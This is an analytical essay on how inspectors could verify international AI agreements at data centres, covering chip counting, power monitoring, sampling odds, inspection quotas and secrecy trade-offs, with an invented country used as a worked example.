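The United States and China have reached some agreements on AI, but these fall well short of declaring data centres. In September 2026 the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

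Trump has opposed going much further. Shortly after the September summit he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). At the November talks in Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China sounds more willing, but a general call for cooperation does not commit it to a register or foreign inspectors.

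Some American companies have accepted outside checks at home. On 29 September 2026 the heads of leading AI firms signed a voluntary accord with Trump that includes independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The Star reported that they lead six major American technology companies. An independent audit of a company's safety controls is very different from an international inspection that counts its chips.

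In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five earlier security arrangements, including the CWC, and expect states to accept openness about AI roughly in proportion to the danger they see. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, and suggest that the United States and China begin with limited declarations about chips and AI research. The two governments would later exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of the data centres involved.

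## What inspections of AI data centres could establish

Suppose Arvenia, the invented country in the previous section, lets inspectors into its Kestrel Valley data centre. They could try to find out how many chips are there, whether they match Arvenia's declaration, and what they are computing. Inspectors could start counting the chips within months, but nobody can yet reliably verify what a large data centre computes.

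The table lists the main methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The time estimates date from late 2024 and assume that governments strongly support the work.

| Method | What it could show | Access needed | Time to get ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and reading their identifiers | How many chips are present, and which | Entry to the halls | Under a year |
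| Jointly monitored exits | That no chips leave or arrive unnoticed | Permanent equipment at the site | Under two years |
| Timing a chip's replies to distant servers | Roughly where the chip is | No entry, but each chip needs a well-protected secret key | 2–4 years |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That the groups can't train one large model together | Entry and cameras, but no code | Under a year |
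| Comparing power use with recordings of approved work | That the chips are doing approved work | Sensors, and a brief look at the code | Under two years |
| Re-running part of a declared job | That the job took place as declared | Full records, opened in a data centre both sides trust | 1–5 years |
| A tamper-proof monitoring processor beside each chip | Which operations the chip performs | Fitting a device to every chip or server | 2–5 years |

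### Counting the chips

If reading one chip's identifier took a minute, ten inspectors could check Kestrel Valley's 20,000 chips in about four working days. At the same speed, checking the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips once would take about 190 people a year. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest a full check when an agreement begins. Inspectors would then return for random checks, and whenever the operator replaces equipment or another government asks for a visit.

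An inspector's count establishes only what was in the data centre on the day it was made. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Cameras and monitored exits would cover the time between visits.

Governments could also check from a distance. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes on-site inspection as established but invasive, and video inspection as invasive mainly during setup. The least invasive option is to time a chip's replies to a server. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. But if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, another machine could reply in its place.

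### Checking them against the declaration

Inspectors can test a declaration by checking a random sample of chips, without reading every identifier. Suppose National Cloud, Arvenia's state-owned provider, has secretly moved 500 of its 20,000 declared chips elsewhere. If inspectors choose 100 entries from the register at random and ask to see those chips, they have a 92% chance of asking for at least one that is missing.

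This check wouldn't reveal 500 extra chips that aren't in the register. To find those, inspectors would have to choose chips in the halls and look them up in the register, again with about a 92% chance of success after 100 chips. The electricity meter would be little help, because another 500 of the site's less powerful chips would add about 0.65 MW to a load of 29 MW, an increase that could easily pass as normal variation.

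The wiring also matters, because Arvenia declares that Hall 3 is separate from Halls 1 and 2, and a few fast cables linking it to them would make that false. Harack and colleagues think operators could prove such claims with methods that arms inspectors already use, such as checking a building against its design, sealing equipment and monitoring the exits.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) suggests modelling the underlying records on the itemised lists that nuclear sites send to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A data centre would confidentially report its memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment as well as its chips. Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low for now because no central body has the power to demand such reports.

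### Working out what the chips compute

A site could pass all these checks and still be training a banned model. The most direct remedy is to let inspectors read the code. This needs no new technology, but it exposes the operator's most valuable secrets. Inspectors may also struggle to confirm that the chips are running that code.

A less intrusive method is to make large training runs physically impractical. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, while answering users' questions takes far fewer chips and sends out little more than text. An agreement could require chips to be divided into groups of, say, 128, with fast links within each group and slow links between groups. Inspectors could check the cables and leave cameras behind. However, the slow links might also block lawful work with images or video, and better methods of training across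 distant sites could make this restriction ineffective.

Power use could also help inspectors check what a chip is doing. They would first record its electrical signature while it did approved work, then watch for departures from that signature. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this method on one Nvidia H200 chip. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

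That is an impressive result for a first test, but the test involved a single chip and a very small model, and the operator did not adapt its tactics to the detector. The method also depends on a reference recording made at the start. If the operator corrupts that recording, the monitor can miss training without raising an alarm.

At Kimpson's rate, a data centre with 20,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could choose to respond only when many chips raised the alarm together, as should happen during a large training run, but a test on one chip can't show how well that would work.

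Re-running part of a declared job would give much stronger evidence about that job. The operator would keep its training data, settings and regular saved copies of the model. Inspectors would choose a short stretch of the job, repeat it in a neutral data centre and compare the results. In principle, the only information to leave the neutral site would be whether the results matched.

The operator might still hand over records of a job it never ran. To prevent this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes devices that turn all traffic entering and leaving a cluster into short digital fingerprints that don't reveal the data. The operator must later produce data that match the fingerprints. The design is still schematic, and it doesn't determine whether a truthfully declared job is allowed.

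Some leading chips already have "confidential computing" features that could produce similar proof from inside the chip. Harack and colleagues judge that governments can't verify rules about data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

### How much computing time inspectors must explain

Inspectors would need to explain only enough of a site's activity to show that the unexplained time was too short for a banned run. How much they would need to explain depends on the agreement's limit.

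The 20,000 H100-equivalents in Kestrel Valley's Halls 1 and 2 could reach the draft superintelligence agreement's training limit of 10²⁴ calculations in about 14 hours. To rule out a banned run in one quarter, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the halls' computing time.

If the limit were 10²⁶, the same halls would need 60 days to reach it. Inspectors would then have to account for only a little over a third of the quarter, but they would also have to make sure that unexplained time did not add up to 60 days over several quarters.

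Losses complicate the comparison of declared calculations with those performed, as they do a mass balance at a chemical plant. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. If an operator declared a job of 10²⁵ calculations but its chips had performed 1.5 times as many, inspectors would have to decide whether repetition explained the difference.

### The lack of a chemical test

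Chemical inspectors can test a sample for a nerve agent or its breakdown products without understanding the rest of a factory's business. Nuclear inspectors have a similar advantage, because centrifuges that enrich uranium scatter distinctive particles. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no obvious equivalent for AI.

A snapshot of one chip's activity can't show a violation, because training a banned model and answering a customer's question both consist of basic arithmetic, and a training run becomes illegal only when its total computation passes a limit. A chip also keeps no trace of last month's work unless someone has logged it. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors could assess a data centre's size but would probably need chips with activity logs to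 detect a forbidden training run.

Sampling is less decisive at ordinary chemical plants than this comparison suggests, because finding triethanolamine at a shampoo factory doesn't show what the owner plans to do with it. Inspectors with complete records of a training run can also repeat part of it and check the results against the recorded ones number by number, which they can't do for a chemical reactor's past production.

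### What a limit on visits would do

The chemical treaty's formula allows 8 visits a year to a country with 100 declared sites but only 20 to a country with 1,000, because a ceiling protects large industries. Suppose an AI agreement copied this formula, five declared sites in each country were breaking the rules, inspectors chose sites at random, and any visit to a violator exposed it.

In the smaller country, the chance that all eight visits miss the violators is 95/100 × 94/99 × 93/98 and so on for eight terms, or about 65%, so the chance of finding at least one is about 35%. The table compares this with three other cases.

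| Sites | Visits a year | Chance of finding at least one of five violators | Chance of catching any particular violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 declared | 8 | 35% | 8% |
| 1,000 declared | 20 | 10% | 2% |
| 40 declared | 40, one to each | 100% | 100% |
| Five violators, all undeclared | Any number, all to declared sites | 0% | 0% |

If the violations continued for ten years and inspectors made a new random choice each year, they would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one in the smaller country and 64% in the larger one. Detection within ten years might be soon enough to expose a long weapons programme, but a developer could train and copy a model within months.

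The result for the larger country depends partly on the assumption that it has only five violators. If 5% of its sites were cheating, as in the smaller country, 20 visits would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one. Random inspections are therefore better at revealing widespread cheating than a single secret project. A government planning such a project would care most about the last column, which shows that its risk of being found is 2% a year.

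Inspectors may not need to select a sample of the largest AI sites, because most countries would have at most a few dozen data centres above 10 MW to declare. If inspectors visited every one, the result would depend on what a visit could reveal rather than on the limit on visits.

If each visit had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, inspectors would have a 97% chance of finding at least one of the five. At 10% per visit, the chance would fall to 41%. A yearly visit to check what the chips were doing could easily have a chance that low, because an operator can switch them to other work within hours and would probably know in advance that inspectors were coming. Visiting every site therefore helps most if inspectors leave behind instruments that keep recording.

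Inspectors who visit only declared sites would not find chips at undeclared ones, and the same is true of chemicals. But a visit to a declared site might still show that 500 registered chips were missing. Chemical weapons inspectors have no comparable list of the chemical reactors a country should have.

### Whether AI belongs in the "dead zone"

Some technologies are much harder to inspect than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies 24 military technologies and identifies two conditions that affect whether states can agree to limit them, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use, and integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

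States need closer inspections when a technology's uses are hard to tell apart, but if the technology is widespread, those inspections also reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement. The table shows how these conditions combine.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles | Agreements with restricted inspections, as with warships |
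| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear technology | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements, as with drones and cyber weapons |

Chemical weapons have a few narrow military uses, but the related civilian industry supplies much of the economy. This helps explain why the Convention allows inspections but lets companies protect their secrets through managed access.

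Data centres look worse on both conditions, because hospitals, AI companies and an army can share one site, as they do at Kestrel Valley, and can even share the same chips. On a strict reading, this puts AI in the dead zone.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives a more mixed assessment. A large AI cluster is a visible industrial site, somewhat like a missile silo, but the hardware inside can have harmless or dangerous uses, much as a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

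An agreement could avoid part of the problem by limiting the size of training runs instead of banning military use. Inspectors would then have to tell a large training run from other work, which is difficult, but they wouldn't need to know whether the model was for a hospital or an army. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), which applies the same two conditions to AI models, also identifies computing power as the most promising place to start separating civilian from military uses. But size is an imperfect guide to danger because, as Daley points out, a model can gain new abilities without a new training run if it is given more computing time when people use it.

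Governments could also make AI less physically integrated with other work. If Arvenia moved its largest training runs to a site with no hospital or military customers, inspectors could look closely without seeing unrelated work. The site would have more in common with a nuclear plant, where states have accepted intrusive inspections. But the move would cost money, and some owners would object.

Harack and colleagues object that earlier work, including *Dual Use Deception*, judged AI verification politically infeasible without considering tools that can check compliance with a rule without revealing the underlying data. If those tools work even when a hostile state tries to defeat them, close inspection would not require wide disclosure. That is still far from certain, since much of the equipment has yet to be built and tested at scale.

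### The Uppsala proposal

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes a new international inspectorate modelled partly on the OPCW. The article, published by Uppsala University, came out of a two-day research event in April 2026 and draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015.

The new body would rely mainly on a monitoring network that collected power-grid data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and data that companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely. They would also visit sites where the network detected something unusual or where a member state asked them to look. Some unusual readings would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another.

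Putting monitoring first makes sense, because chips can be switched to new tasks much faster than inspectors can travel. In the treaties studied, international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as did inspectors whom states sent to check each other.

The treaty record gives weaker support for the inspectorate. International inspectors appear in 47% of the multilateral cases and 5% of the bilateral ones, which suggests that they suit agreements with many members, though more than half of the multilateral cases had none. An agreement between only the United States and China might follow the bilateral pattern, with each country inspecting the other. Under a 1987 missile treaty, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

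Automatic triggers address a failure of the chemical system, in which no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. But someone would still have to decide how much evidence should trigger an inspection. If the threshold were too low, inspectors would spend their time on new factories and faulty meters, and if it required overwhelming evidence, it would rarely be met. The host would also still have to let the inspectors in.

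Another weakness in state-led economies is that most of the network's data would come from the country under inspection. In Arvenia, the state owns the main cloud provider, runs the customs office and might own the power grid, so it could alter several supposedly independent records at once. Chip makers' records and satellite images would be harder for it to control, so the network should give them more weight.

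The article also contrasts the nerve agent sarin, which has no civilian use, with AI chips, which can train either a medical model or a cyberweapon. This contrast understates how useful the chemical precedent is, because OPCW inspectors spend most of their time at factories whose products have civilian uses. The faster pace of change in AI, which the article also raises, is a more serious difficulty. The Convention's 1997 inspection rules still largely work, but AI changes so much every 6 to 24 months that its inspectors would have to keep revising their rules.

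International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This gap may be a smaller obstacle to recruitment than it looks, because only some inspectors would need those engineers' skills, to examine code and training records. The inspectorate could train technicians to count chips, check seals and trace cables.

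### What inspectors might learn by accident

Different inspection methods risk exposing different secrets. Harack and colleagues think a walk through a data centre would reveal little beyond the layout, equipment and connections that inspectors came to check. That exposure is probably tolerable for a commercial site.

Trade secrets are much more exposed when inspectors examine the work itself. A company's code and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, may have cost billions of dollars to produce. Re-running a job would mean putting this code and these weights in a neutral data centre that both sides had to trust. Harack and colleagues warn that few institutions, if any, can withstand sustained attacks from the most capable states, so a site holding several countries' secrets would be an attractive target.

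Even a power sensor can leak information. Under some conditions, a spy could extract data from a chip using power readings taken 1,000 times a second, according to Harack and colleagues. Kimpson's monitor took almost 200,000 readings a second. Averaging the readings would be much safer, but inspectors would probably detect less hidden training. They could instead process detailed readings in a sealed device that reported only alarms, if both sides trusted the device.

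Inspections could also expose customers' secrets. A hospital that rents chips in Hall 1, for example, has not agreed to show patient records to foreign inspectors. Digital fingerprints would protect the records until someone had to re-run the hospital's job, which would require the real data. Test data containing no patient records might let inspectors check the software, but it would not prove what the hospital had run.

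Ordinary facts about a site can be sensitive to governments. Daley writes that a monitor might learn how quickly a state could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security. Another government could combine a series of harmless reports with satellite images and job advertisements to work out when a new model was due. It could also keep the reports and analyse them later with better AI.

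Daley proposes "filterability", which means designing each channel to separate the proof of compliance from everything else. The inspected side could then check what inspectors had collected and kept. For military chips, Harack and colleagues suggest data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors would examine and fit with monitors before the army moved them to secret locations. Other governments could monitor the chips' work without learning the locations they would need for a missile strike.

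With either idea, governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Scientists could estimate what inspectors would detect under each quota, but deciding how much risk to take was up to governments. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which most needed on-site inspection.

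### Whether open and state-led economies would pay the same price

In an open economy, much of the burden would fall on private companies that could resist in public. An AI developer could sue, lobby lawmakers or warn that inspectors would pass its methods to a foreign rival. Cloud customers could move their data elsewhere. This resistance would slow an agreement, but it would also expose sloppy confidentiality rules before inspections began.

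A state-led government could order National Cloud to admit inspectors and absorb any commercial loss. Separating company secrets from state secrets would be harder, because the same ministry might own the site, buy its services and decide what counts as confidential. A request to see ordinary customer records could therefore become a national security dispute. The United States could have the same problem wherever its armed forces rent commercial computing, so state-led economies differ from it only in degree.

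Authoritarian governments may have a further reason to resist inspections. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared they would learn how his security services protected him. A government that uses data centres to watch its own citizens might have similar fears, even if it had no banned AI project. This motive depends more on how a government holds power than on how much of the economy it owns. India's large state sector, for example, does not by itself give it this reason to keep inspectors out.

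The same visit can also reveal more in one country than in another. Harack and colleagues point out that a state loses no secrecy from an inspection if other governments already know everything the inspectors would see. Planning records, company reports and journalists probably reveal more about American data centres than about Chinese ones. If so, China would give up more secrecy than the United States under identical inspections, even if both were complying, and could reasonably ask for something in return.
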